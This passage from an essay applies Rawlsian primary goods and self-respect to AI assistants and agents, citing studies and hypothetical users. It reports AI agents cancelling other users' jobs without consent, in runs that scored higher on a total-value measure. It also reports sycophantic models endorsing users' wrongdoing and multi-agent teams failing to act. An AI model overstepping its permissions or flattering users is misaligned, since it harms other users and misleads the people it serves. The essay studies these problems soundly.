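Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when agents for different people share something scarce. They compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. Here are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings, with agents that could send one another messages:

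| What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 70% |

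In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or made a booking together, and one user made a special request, such as to have only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

Unlike Leila and Owen, who worked too hard, many of these agents did too little. As teams sharing the overnight budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, Opus agents often gave an urgent patient a later day when they could have moved a routine appointment instead. In the joint orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its working context when it ordered.

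OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so anyone who measured only the total value of finished jobs would have approved of it.

Paliskara and colleagues raised Opus's success rate from 70 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's, by giving the clinic agents simple rules: book urgent patients the same day, finish the booking before ending the call, and act on information from relatives. But they had already decided which patients were urgent and how much each computing job was worth. An AI dividing a city's mobility fund would first need a way to compare the bicycles with the wheelchairs.

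### Means for harmful ends

All-purpose means also serve bad purposes. A car and a phone are as useful to a burglar as to a nurse, and societies usually let both people own them and punish the burglary. An AI developer may have less chance than a society does to intervene later. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

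Moonshot therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3 per cent. Removing the material took away fewer than 10 of the 57 points the score would otherwise have gained. Much of the ability to attack software seems to come with the ability to write it, so a developer can't easily supply one without the other.

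The cuts have a drawback, since Moonshot also says open models help organisations find flaws in their own software. They also do little to stop an attacker who can download a rival model such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. They still seem reasonable for a model that Moonshot can't take back. Refusing to help with cyberattacks is not neutral between everything people might want, but Rawls never thought a just society should help people harm others.

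### Access to AI as a primary good

AI may itself be one of the means people hold unequally. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having no AI agent, having a worse one and having fewer of them. The number matters because someone who can run a hundred agents has something closer to a workforce than a tool. The paper discusses a proposal for universal basic agency, which treats access to agents as a primary good in Rawls's sense, an all-purpose means to which every citizen has a claim.

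AI is useful for very different ends, as Ruth's reading and the historian's budget show. A resourcist might reply that people can buy an agent with income, which is already on Rawls's list, but the same subscription does not help everyone equally. Gabriel and colleagues describe research on voice assistants that often failed to understand speakers of African American Vernacular English, some of whom changed how they spoke to make the devices work. Sen's point about conversion applies here too, and it suggests that a guarantee should cover what people can do with an agent as well as whether they have one.

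A monk may not want an AI agent. Going without one does him little harm while offices still accept letters, but Sharp and colleagues warn that people without agents could be at a disadvantage if public services start to assume that everybody has one. Anyone who wants to make AI a primary good should therefore also protect people who decline it.

### Floors, caps and rules

One remedy is to guarantee everyone a threshold, such as a free public agent of decent quality. In the contest, giving Owen the same AI as Leila raises his expected gain from 11 to 25. But if Leila then buys a better one that halves her costs again, she wins two-thirds of the time and Owen's expected gain falls back to 11, even though his own AI is no worse. Cases like this support a view that *Priority and Position* attributes to Scanlon, Brighouse and Swift, among others. On this view, even people who care only about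 how well off everyone is in absolute terms have a reason to want equal shares of positional goods.

A threshold does much more good where people aren't competing. Ruth can read with a basic app even if her neighbour has a better one, and a public agent that finds unclaimed benefits helps people entitled to them without taking anything from other claimants.

Limits on relative advantage suit pure contests better. If a rule held Leila and Owen to 25 units of effort each, cheap AI would save them money, and both would gain 37.5. Freelancer.com could similarly limit how many applications a person sends each week. But a limit on the two laboratories would also slow the vaccine, and Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on the power of agents could hold back innovation. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman similarly argues against capping what families spend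 on schooling, because some of what rich families spend also benefits poorer children. That may be true of schools, but one applicant's better cover letter has no obvious benefit for anyone else.

People can sometimes avoid the contest. Increasing supply would work for university places but not for lakeside cottages. Employers can stop relying on letters and pay a few applicants to do an hour's trial work. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. Such credentials might suit two neighbours haggling over a bicycle, but a tenant who needs a flat by Friday can't wait for a landlord whose agent is as weak as their own.

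The remaining remedy is to set rules for the agents themselves. Gabriel and colleagues think this works where a law already settles what people should do, provided regulators penalise companies whose assistants break it. They doubt that anyone could write rules in advance for every case, such as whether to buy a ticket for fireworks that are visible from the street. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing technical standards let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none determines who gets the resource when many agents request it. It could be auctioned, which would favour the rich, or allocated by queue, which would favour whoever has the fastest agent.

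A single assistant can't solve the problem by holding back. If Owen's assistant refused to help him compete, he would drop from 25 to 11 and Leila would rise to 44, so any restraint has to apply to both of them. His assistant can still tell him when a tenth draft is unlikely to improve his chances. It can also focus more on help that doesn't depend on beating anyone, such as finding a cheaper heating tariff, which would save him money even if all his neighbours switched too.

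## The social bases of self-respect

The man writing the history of his town could have cheaper heating, a part-time job at the archive and every Friday free, and still give up because he no longer believes the book is worth writing. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good". Without it, nothing may seem worth doing, or people may lack the will to pursue what they value, and money and liberty are then of little use to them. He thought the parties behind the veil of ignorance would give up almost anything to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect.

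Rawls gives self-respect two parts. One is a person's sense of his own value, including a secure conviction that his plan of life is worth carrying out. The other is confidence in his ability to carry it out, so far as that is in his power. The historian could lose one and keep the other. He might doubt that he can write the town's history while still being sure that it deserves one, or he might write fluently but doubt that the work is worthwhile.

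According to Rawls, people's sense of their own worth depends on having a plan that uses their abilities in an interesting way, and on being appreciated by others whom they esteem in return. He thought it was usually enough for a person to belong to one group whose members value that person's activities. The group, which could be a pub darts team, doesn't have to achieve anything remarkable by outside standards.

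### The attitude and its bases

In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Rawls lists the social bases of self-respect as a primary good, rather than self-respect itself, because no government can give people a conviction of their own worth. These bases are the institutional features that support self-respect. A woman may have all of them and still despise herself, or keep her self-respect under laws that treat her as an inferior.

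If an AI's goal were the attitude of self-respect, as measured by a questionnaire, it could do well by telling people that they are wonderful. Such compliments would not improve its score if its goal were the social bases of self-respect.

Rawls's main candidate for a social basis of self-respect is equal citizenship. If people's status depended on their place in the distribution of income, nobody could rise without somebody else falling. Equal liberties avoid this problem because everyone can have them in full. Rawls admits that some people's sense of worth may still depend on their job and income. If necessary, he would count the damage to their self-respect when working out how badly off they are.

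Many critics think this argument confuses two attitudes. *Rawlsian Self-Respect* (Stark 2012) sets out their objection before answering it. To pursue their aims, people need to believe that those aims are worthwhile, but equal liberties support a different attitude, the recognition that one is an equal citizen. Having the same vote as the mayor gives the historian no reason to think his book is good, and he could write it with great conviction without ever thinking about his civil status.

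Stark proposes that we understand self-respect as the belief that one's contribution to society matters. She argues that self-respect can't just mean valuing one's ends, because adopting an end already involves valuing it, so everyone would have self-respect. But someone can fail to value the work he contributes. Stark imagines Marty, a chef who has made gourmet cooking one of his ends. To respect himself, he doesn't have to think that cooking is better than selling houses, only that it isn't pointless. If he later joined a monastery, he could believe the same of a life of contemplation.

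Stark's first step seems too quick, because the historian can care about his book and still suspect that caring about it is a mistake. She also concedes that her interpretation departs from what Rawls wrote. But it helps explain how people with full rights can lose their self-respect when they lose their work.

### Comparisons with other people

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others. In his example, a man in an isolated village sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150. Nobody else there sinks more than one, so he thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, arrives. If self-esteem always works like this, equal rights can't provide it, because a person can't stand out by having what everyone has. Nozick thought it would help more if people valued many different activities, which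 is close to Rawls's hope that everyone will find a group that appreciates them.

Rawls can also reply that self-respect and self-esteem are different. He used the words interchangeably in 1971, but Stark notes that he later separated them. *Self-Respect and Justice* similarly distinguishes recognising that one is a person, with the standing that brings, from judging how good a person one is. West's arrival lowers the villager's opinion of his own basketball skill, but it doesn't make him any less of a person or a citizen.

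This reply works better for Rawls's first part of self-respect than for his second. Confidence in one's abilities usually involves some comparison. The literary translator whose publishers started using AI needs to believe that she translates well enough for somebody to want her work, and AI might affect her as West affected the villager. Chess players have known for decades that computers can beat them, and they still take pride in beating one another. She could likewise take pride in being the best translator in her circle. But a publisher can choose a cheap AI model over any human translator, so she may lose her living even if she keeps her pride.

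### Whether equal rights are enough without work

Rawls came to think that work matters a great deal. Udell (2016) points out that he favoured full employment from the beginning and later proposed that government act as employer of last resort. In a passage from *Political Liberalism* reproduced in the online collection For Work / Against Work, Rawls says that people without long-term security and the opportunity for meaningful work lose both their self-respect and the sense that they are members of society "and not simply caught in it".

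If that is right, equal liberties are not enough to support self-respect, and the opportunity for meaningful work is also one of its social bases. Yet Udell notes that Rawls never included full employment among his principles of justice. *Rawls on Meaningful Work and Freedom* (2015) criticises Rawls's ideal society for not securing a right to meaningful work, and argues that radically reorganising workplaces would conflict with his individualistic idea of freedom.

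Rawls had some reason to hesitate, because a state that decides which work is meaningful is no longer very neutral between ways of life. He said that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim to public funds. But a surfer whose friends admire his surfing seems to meet Rawls's 1971 conditions for self-respect without a job. An employer of last resort would partly avoid this difficulty, because the surfer could turn down the job it guarantees him. But the job might not support the self-respect of someone who suspects that officials invented it to keep him busy.

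### Work and cash in a refugee camp

It is hard to find out whether work gives people something that income does not, because employed people have more money and may have been happier to begin with. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated work from income in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They assigned people at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

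- **Work.** People walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, on an average of three days a week.
- **Cash.** People received the same amount of money for answering a weekly survey, which the other groups also answered.
- **Comparison.** People received only a small fee for the survey.

The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and several other things into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21. Cash raised it by 0.06, which was too little to rule out chance. People in the work group were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than those in the comparison group. They also felt physically ill less often and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

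At the end, the researchers offered the workers another week of work and asked what pay they would accept. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. About 55 per cent preferred unpaid work to answering a short survey for 200 taka (roughly $2.50), about as much as the average participant had in savings.

One question came close to measuring self-respect in Rawls's sense. Participants gave a 10 to the person who brought the most value to their family, then ranked themselves on the same scale. Work raised people's rankings of themselves, and cash seemed to lower them slightly, though that estimate was too uncertain to be sure. The difference between work and cash came almost entirely from men, who ranked themselves higher when they worked and lower when they only received money. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. This probably has a lot to do with that community's expectation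 that men will provide for their families, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Work had less effect on how people ranked themselves in the wider community, and most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for family ranking. The job also gave people few extra conversations. Rawls expected self-respect to come from public status and groups of associates, but in this case the family seems to have mattered more.

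The experiment can't show whether equal liberties would have been enough, because the refugees didn't have them. They had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, they could not work legally in Bangladesh, and soldiers restricted their movements. Only 11 per cent had worked in the month before the study, and 78 per cent screened positive for depression. A secure citizen with a pension might miss work much less, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other places and kinds of job.

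Still, the result suggests that cash may not make up for everything people lose when AI takes over their work. If the government replaced all of the translator's lost income, her index of income and wealth would not change, but she might still feel that nobody needed her skills. An AI that aimed only at people's incomes would have no reason to take this into account. The experiment also gives some support to the idea of an employer of last resort, because people valued the job even though the researchers had designed it.

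### Whether anyone can distribute respect

The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to treating respect as a good that people can hold in larger or smaller shares. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) explains that, for Young, income is the same thing whoever holds it, but respect is a matter of how people treat one another, so it cannot be divided that way.

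Rawls can accept most of this, since he distributes only the social bases. A law that allows same-sex couples to marry changes their legal standing directly, whatever their neighbours think. But Nancy Fraser, another political theorist, gives the example of a black Wall Street banker who has money and equal rights but can't get a taxi to stop for him, because the drivers refuse to treat him as an equal.

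Unlike people who reduce respect to distribution, Axel Honneth argued that economic injustice is itself a failure of recognition, because low pay reflects a low opinion of someone's contribution. Fraser replies that a company may lay people off because it makes more money elsewhere, without anyone thinking less of their work. The translator's publishers may admire her translations and drop her anyway. Honneth could answer that a market which lets this happen already reflects what society values, but by that reasoning almost any price would count as a failure of recognition.

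Fraser concludes that justice requires both distribution and recognition. Her standard, parity of participation, is that all adults should be able to deal with one another as peers. This requires that people have enough material resources and that established cultural norms do not mark some groups as inferior. The standard also limits what people can demand. White supremacists who say that living beside other races damages their self-esteem have no claim, because satisfying them would subordinate others.

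Engelmann and Susser apply the standard to AI models that produce text and images. They would ask whether a depiction helps or hinders people's ability to take part in society as equals, whereas researchers often try to make these models depict social groups more accurately. An image search once returned mostly men for "doctors" and mostly women for "nurses", which roughly matched the American workforce but may still have reinforced the idea that women belong in lower-status jobs. Engelmann and Susser also ask who has the authority to decide what counts as an accurate picture of a group when its members disagree and the group keeps changing.

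That seems a better question, but it is hard for a developer to act on. Fraser denied that any metric could settle it, and Engelmann and Susser want the public to decide through debate. But an image model has to draw a nurse whenever a user asks for one, even before that debate is settled. The standard also protects the standing of groups, which is only part of what Rawls meant by self-respect. A model would fail it by always showing women of Ruth's age as helpless. Correcting that would remove an insult, but Ruth could still doubt that her plans were worth pursuing.

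### Assistants that flatter

AI assistants often tell people that their plans are worthwhile. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with an example in which someone proposes a paper about sycophantic chatbots and Google's Gemini 3 Pro calls it a "high-impact research topic". This praise comes partly from training that rewards models for answers people like.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is in AI models and how it affects people. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The tests included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had decided that the writers of these posts had behaved badly,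 but the models sided with the writers in 51 per cent of cases.

In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, participants then received either approving or disapproving replies about a personal conflict. These are the differences between people who got approval and people who got disapproval:

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
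| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict of their own | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants trusted the approving AI more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. They rated a reply lower when the researchers said it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much.

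The study had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them too sure. Flattery also doesn't always distort decisions. In an experiment with 1,500 people, quoted by Human Progress, advice from a measurably flattering model moved choices away from people's initial leanings on average. Cheng and colleagues may have found larger effects because they studied quarrels, where people badly want to hear that they were right.

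*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* measures something closer to self-esteem than feeling in the right about a quarrel is. After brief conversations with flattering chatbots, people were more inclined to think themselves better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. They also considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

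### What praise is worth

Suppose the historian thinks there is an even chance that his first chapter is good. A frank friend praises nine good chapters in ten and two bad ones in ten, so her praise should raise his estimate to about 82 per cent. A flattering assistant praises every good chapter and 95 per cent of bad ones, so its praise should raise his estimate only to about 51 per cent. If he assumes the assistant is as frank as his friend, he will be about 82 per cent confident on almost no evidence.

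He may still feel better, and perhaps write more. Rawls says that support from associates protects people against self-doubt when things go wrong, and a discouraged writer may need encouragement more than an exact estimate of his talent. Truthful praise can also correct a mistake. Someone whose parents always called her stupid may have far too low an opinion of herself, and an assistant can point out what she has done well.

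But praise that ignores the facts is a poor basis for self-respect. Rawls considers a caste society in which people accept their place because they believe providence assigned it to them. They may well feel secure, but he does not allow a just society to solve the problem of status by spreading false beliefs. He was writing about institutions, and friends can be forgiven an occasional white lie. An assistant that tells millions of people their work is brilliant is harder to excuse, particularly if they think it is impartial. The historian's confidence could also collapse when he shows the book to someone who knows the subject.

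Even honest praise from an AI assistant may not support self-respect in the way Rawls thought other people's appreciation does. He had in mind people we esteem, whose company we enjoy, and whose own plans we can appreciate in return. Some users may come to see an AI this way. For most, its accurate feedback probably strengthens their confidence in what they can do, the second part of self-respect, more than their conviction that it was worth doing.

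An assistant can support that conviction less directly, by telling the historian which chapter is weak and why, and by mentioning that the local history society likes to hear work in progress. Some members will want to know who owned the mill, though they may not all admire the book.

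## Whether an AI should expand people's means or promote outcomes

An assistant that tells the historian about the local history society gives him an opportunity and leaves the rest to him. It could instead aim at a result, such as a finished book or a man who is glad of the life he chose. The argument for stopping at the opportunity has four premises:

1. People disagree deeply about what makes a life go well.
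2. Some means, such as money, information and legal rights, help people on nearly every view of well-being.
3. An AI can expand those means without choosing between the views.
4. An AI that can help people without choosing between their views should not choose.

So an AI should expand people's means and leave the outcomes to them.

The first premise is true of theories of welfare but less true of particular cases. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist could disagree about the historian's cold flat, but all three would offer a painkiller to a man with a broken leg. Disagreement between theories is no reason to avoid promoting an outcome that people agree is good.

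The second premise holds for modest amounts of most means. But another casino harms the gambler, and a better cover letter stops helping Owen once Leila has one too.

The third premise is true when an assistant finds somebody a cheaper heating tariff. It is doubtful when providing one kind of means leaves less for another. If a council can afford reading apps or taxi subsidies but not both, its AI can't choose between them without some idea of which matters more. An assistant with one user can often ask which matters more to that person, but a thousand applicants to the council will give different answers.

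The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise, even though that premise sounds modest. A doctor could avoid taking a view about health by giving each patient the money for treatment, but few patients would want this, because they came for her judgement. Similarly, if a man asks an AI to help him become less lonely, he has chosen the outcome, so the AI imposes nothing on him by pursuing it.

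### Where Rawls stopped

In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Rawls uses primary goods to compare people only in questions of justice about the basic structure of society. He does not extend the argument to helpers in general and accepts that friends, doctors and teachers go by other standards. His reason is that needs depend on roles, and primary goods are what people need as citizens. A citizen who is also a patient or a student has other needs in those roles, which Rawls's list does not cover.

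In their introduction, Sen and Williams suggest another reason for treating public decisions differently from personal ones. A large, open society plausibly needs general rules that it can explain to its members, whereas a person making her own decisions may weigh several values without a formula. They are discussing utilitarianism, but the argument also applies to primary goods. A short list of goods ignores a great deal about people, which may be acceptable if it gives the public a rule that everyone can check. An AI helping a single user has much less need for such a rule, and so much less reason to ignore those details.

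A developer who wants to rely on Rawls therefore has to show that the AI's work belongs to the basic structure.

### AI as part of the basic structure

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that principles of distributive justice apply to some AI systems. Courts use risk scores when they decide on bail and parole. Governments use models to decide who gets welfare or public housing, lenders and insurers use them to choose customers, and job sites use them to decide who sees which vacancies. Gabriel reads Rawls as having two grounds for applying these principles to a practice, and argues that these systems now meet both.

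One ground is what Rawls called background justice. Even if each bargain between two people is fair, the effects can add up until some people are too poor to refuse whatever the rich offer them. Institutions have to counteract this, and models that allocate credit and welfare can now reduce this effect or make it worse. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's comparison between an engineer, who doesn't change a bridge by studying it, and a lender, who makes a borrower more likely to default by labeling her a risk and charging her more.

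The other ground is that a practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances, which is clearly true of a model that ends someone's food subsidy.

Gabriel argues that citizens are entitled to a justification they could accept despite their different beliefs, so a company can't defend a welfare model by pointing to its profits. Gabriel also concludes that privacy may now belong among the basic liberties, and that the model should do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would. Suppose one housing model processes 1,000 applications a day but wrongly rejects 8 per cent of homeless applicants, while another processes 600 and wrongly rejects 3 per cent. The first model's speed counts in its favour only if it leaves the worst-off better off overall.

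This covers an AI that divides a city's mobility fund, and probably one that drafts its traffic code. Gabriel thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably have profound effects too, because they influence what people believe and want, but he is less sure that background justice depends on them. He calls the attempt to extend the principles to these systems "somewhat inconclusive".

The case for including personal assistants may strengthen as people rely on them to find jobs and claim benefits. If 80 per cent of eligible people with a good assistant claimed a housing benefit, but only 50 per cent of those without one did, assistants would affect incomes much as a change in the benefit rules would.

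Even then, an assistant would not have to treat every conversation as a question about primary goods. Justice can limit a practice without determining its purpose. Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure, but nobody expects a mother to choose a bedtime story by its effect on her daughter's income and liberties. Gabriel makes a similar point about activities outside the basic structure, such as the media, which Rawls still required to be compatible with a fair chance of political influence for every citizen. An assistant could likewise serve its user's ends but refuse to help a landlord turn away black tenants.

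### When everyone would prefer something else

Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, objects to using means, whether primary goods or capabilities, as an ultimate standard even for judging societies. He argues that when a theory counts several kinds of means, it is generally possible to make everyone better off by departing from what the theory requires. In a passage that Kelleher quotes, Kaplow makes an exception for cases where means and ends happen to fit perfectly.

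Suppose an AI must give Ruth and the historian equal amounts of two goods, so it sends each of them £20 a week in taxi vouchers and £20 in book tokens. Ruth would rather have a second visit to her sister than the books, and the historian walks everywhere. Both would be better off if she had all the vouchers and he had all the tokens, but then neither good would be divided equally.

Giving them cash would solve this problem, but a target with only one good can also go wrong. Rawls mentions that the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the difference principle, when applied only to income, conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. For example, a policy might raise the lowest incomes from £33,000 to £36,000 by lengthening the working week from 38 hours to 48, even though everyone would rather have the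 free time.

Rawls did not think this conflict was serious, and he also held that any agreement by citizens to give up their basic liberties is void. Kaplow thinks his own result should trouble people who value freedom, autonomy or consent as well as those who value only well-being, presumably because a theory of means can forbid a change that everyone would agree to.

One reply is that an AI seldom knows people's ends well enough to do better than by supplying means. Kaplow can accept this, since he thinks means-based theories are appealing for instrumental reasons. But the reply depends on how much the AI knows. Suppose a charity's AI can send each client either a voucher, worth 7 to anyone, or an item it thinks the client wants, worth 10 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. If the AI is right half the time, the item is worth 6 on average, so the voucher is better. If it is right more than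 62.5 per cent of the time, the item is better.

An assistant that talks to someone every day might soon pass that mark, but it would still be uncertain which theory of well-being is true. Even if it knew the historian perfectly, it could not tell from that whether his misery should count for more than his book.

A second reply is Rawls's point that citizens with conflicting views need a standard they can all accept, though he adds that the standard only has to fit their sense of justice closely enough for them to keep cooperating. This is a good reply for the mobility fund, because an applicant who doesn't get her taxi fares can check a published rule about income and mobility but can't check a model's estimate of how much she would have flourished. It is a weak reply for a personal assistant, because the main person who has to accept its standard is the user.

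The third reply appeals to respect for choice. If Ruth and the historian have the vouchers and tokens, they can make the swap themselves. If an AI makes it for them because it predicts they would agree, it is treating its prediction as their consent. But this reply answers Kaplow only where people can trade. A single employee usually can't exchange part of her salary for a shorter week unless her employer or the law allows it.

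Resourcists also have an answer that does not depend on how well means serve ends. In an example of Pogge's that Kelleher reports, a world where everyone had one working kidney would, considered abstractly, be better than ours, where some people have two and others none. Yet most people think individuals have a claim to their own kidneys, which limits what a government may do to improve the distribution. This shows why an AI should not take things from people to produce better outcomes, but it gives the AI no reason to keep increasing what people have.

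### Proposals to aim at flourishing

Some researchers want AI to aim at outcomes more directly. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as be safe. They compare AI safety research to psychology in the decades when it mostly studied illness. A model can avoid every listed harm and still do people little good. Satisfying users' preferences is not enough either, because users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

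They decline to choose a theory of well-being. They add perfectionism to hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Perfectionism holds that people flourish by exercising human capacities well, including courage and practical wisdom. They expect the four to support one another, since virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness.

That often happens, but the historian's plan is a hard case because writing the book uses his best abilities and makes him miserable. Combining the theories only postpones the choice between them until they conflict, which is when the AI most needs an answer. Laukkonen and colleagues partly accept this, saying that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI is "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

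Laukkonen and colleagues' main safeguard is that users and communities should decide what the AI aims at. One person might want a model that simply follows instructions, and another might want one that holds her to her long-term plans. They would also count an assistant as successful if it helps someone finish a task while building the skills to do or supervise it without help, which in practice brings their target close to capabilities. Letting communities decide is riskier than letting users decide, because a young woman whose church configures her assistant may not have agreed to the aims it chose.

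Ashton Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. Companies could keep their ordinary models but would also offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, for advice about relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Users could also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant objected to something, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

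In one example, a woman keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer on any one evening, but after several weeks of such answers she may have put off looking honestly at the situation. Companies usually train models on people's judgements of single replies, so the training never penalises repeated reassurance.

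Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that could help an AI promote users' well-being. The cheapest comes from scoring each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another perspective. A more expensive signal comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive comes from following up with users and comparing whole conversations by how much clarity or regret they led to. For larger studies, researchers could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

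For the person waiting on a reply, this seems better than endless reassurance. But once someone has to choose a measure, it is hard to maintain Anderson and colleagues' claim that their proposal doesn't require a commitment to any one philosophical doctrine. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who go half-time to write a book say a year later that they are less satisfied with their lives. A coach trained on those reports would learn to discourage such plans, while one trained on progress towards people's own goals would learn to encourage them. The historian would get opposite advice from the two coaches, and both companies could truthfully say that they had optimised for his well-being.

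Letting users choose the mode helps if they know what they are choosing. Anderson and colleagues ask companies to disclose what each mode optimises for, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer people.

### What a good assistant does

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Companies that have people rate a chatbot's replies typically ask whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether it satisfies the rater's own preferences.

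The standard for a general assistant would be what people expect of a good one. A good assistant would not assume it knew someone's preferences, and it would pay attention to the values behind a request and to other people's interests. When someone faced a hard choice, it would help them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best.

On this view, the choice between means and outcomes depends on the job. A doctor aims at her patients' health, while a librarian finds people the books they want without checking whether reading them makes them happier. This is harder for a general assistant, which may be asked for a budget, advice about chest pain and help with a child's homework in the same hour, and so has to notice when its role has changed. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned distress or lost sleep and the assistant carried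 on as an enthusiastic collaborator.

Requiring neutrality about hard choices may also be too strict. If the historian asks outright whether the assistant would go half-time, a good assistant could surely give an opinion and say how unsure it is.

### A child, a sleepless man and a gift

Three users show where the targets differ. Ada, who is nine, asks an assistant at 11 p.m. for another chapter of a story it has been inventing for her. Daniel has hardly slept since his wife left him on Monday, and at 3 a.m. on Thursday he wants help resigning from his job by email. Joan, who is 62 and calm, wants to give £70,000 of her £80,000 savings to a charity that prevents blindness.

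| Target | Ada | Daniel | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the user's means | Offer more stories, unless her future opportunities count | Protect his salary | Argue against the gift |
| Promote the user's well-being | End the story | Get him to rest first | Depends on the theory of well-being |
| Act as a good assistant would | End the story | Urge him to wait until he has slept | Check the facts, then help |

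Every plausible theory of well-being implies that Ada should go to sleep, and she is too young to judge this for herself. An assistant that talks to her at night partly stands in for her parents, who are benefactors in Scanlon's sense. An assistant that aims to expand her means would reach the same conclusion only if it counted her later opportunities, as Nussbaum does when she defends compulsory schooling.

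This doesn't allow the assistant to decide everything for Ada. Reasonable families will disagree about the right outcome when a child asks whether God exists or whether she should give up the violin. If Ada asks, the assistant can answer, but it should leave her upbringing to her parents and, as she gets older, to her.

Daniel is an adult and is entitled to leave his job. But a list of his options would be little use to him at three in the morning. He resembles the man in London and Heidari's example who boards the wrong train, except that Daniel has the facts and is in no state to weigh them. Waiting until he has slept would do him very little harm, whereas his employer may hold him to the email.

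Anderson and colleagues suggest that in such cases an assistant should slow the conversation down, say what seems to be happening and, if necessary, encourage the person to get help from someone else. If Daniel said he might hurt himself, it should urge him to contact a crisis line or emergency services immediately. It should not deceive him, for instance by pretending to have sent the email. If he has rested by Monday and still wants to resign, the assistant no longer has this reason to resist.

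Joan's gift would leave her with less money and fewer options, so an AI that tried to maximize her means would argue against it. An AI that aimed at her life satisfaction might also argue against it, depending on how earlier donors had answered the questionnaire. Neither objection is relevant, because Joan is not trying to improve her own life. For Rawls, people's fair shares are theirs to use for their own ends, and giving money away is one such use. A developer could allow for this by judging the AI on the means it makes available to Joan, not on how much she has left after using them.

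The opposite problem arises if the AI aims to expand everyone's means and gives priority to the worst-off. The £70,000 would probably do far more for people who are going blind than for Joan, so the AI would have a reason to press her to give it away even if she had only asked for a better savings account. A government could reasonably follow this rule when setting its aid budget, but Joan would be right to feel that an assistant following it was working for somebody else.

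A good assistant would check that the charity is genuine and that nobody is pressuring her. It would ask how she would pay for a new boiler, and tell her if spreading the gift over several years would bring the charity more in tax relief. If she still wanted to give the money, it should help her make the transfer.
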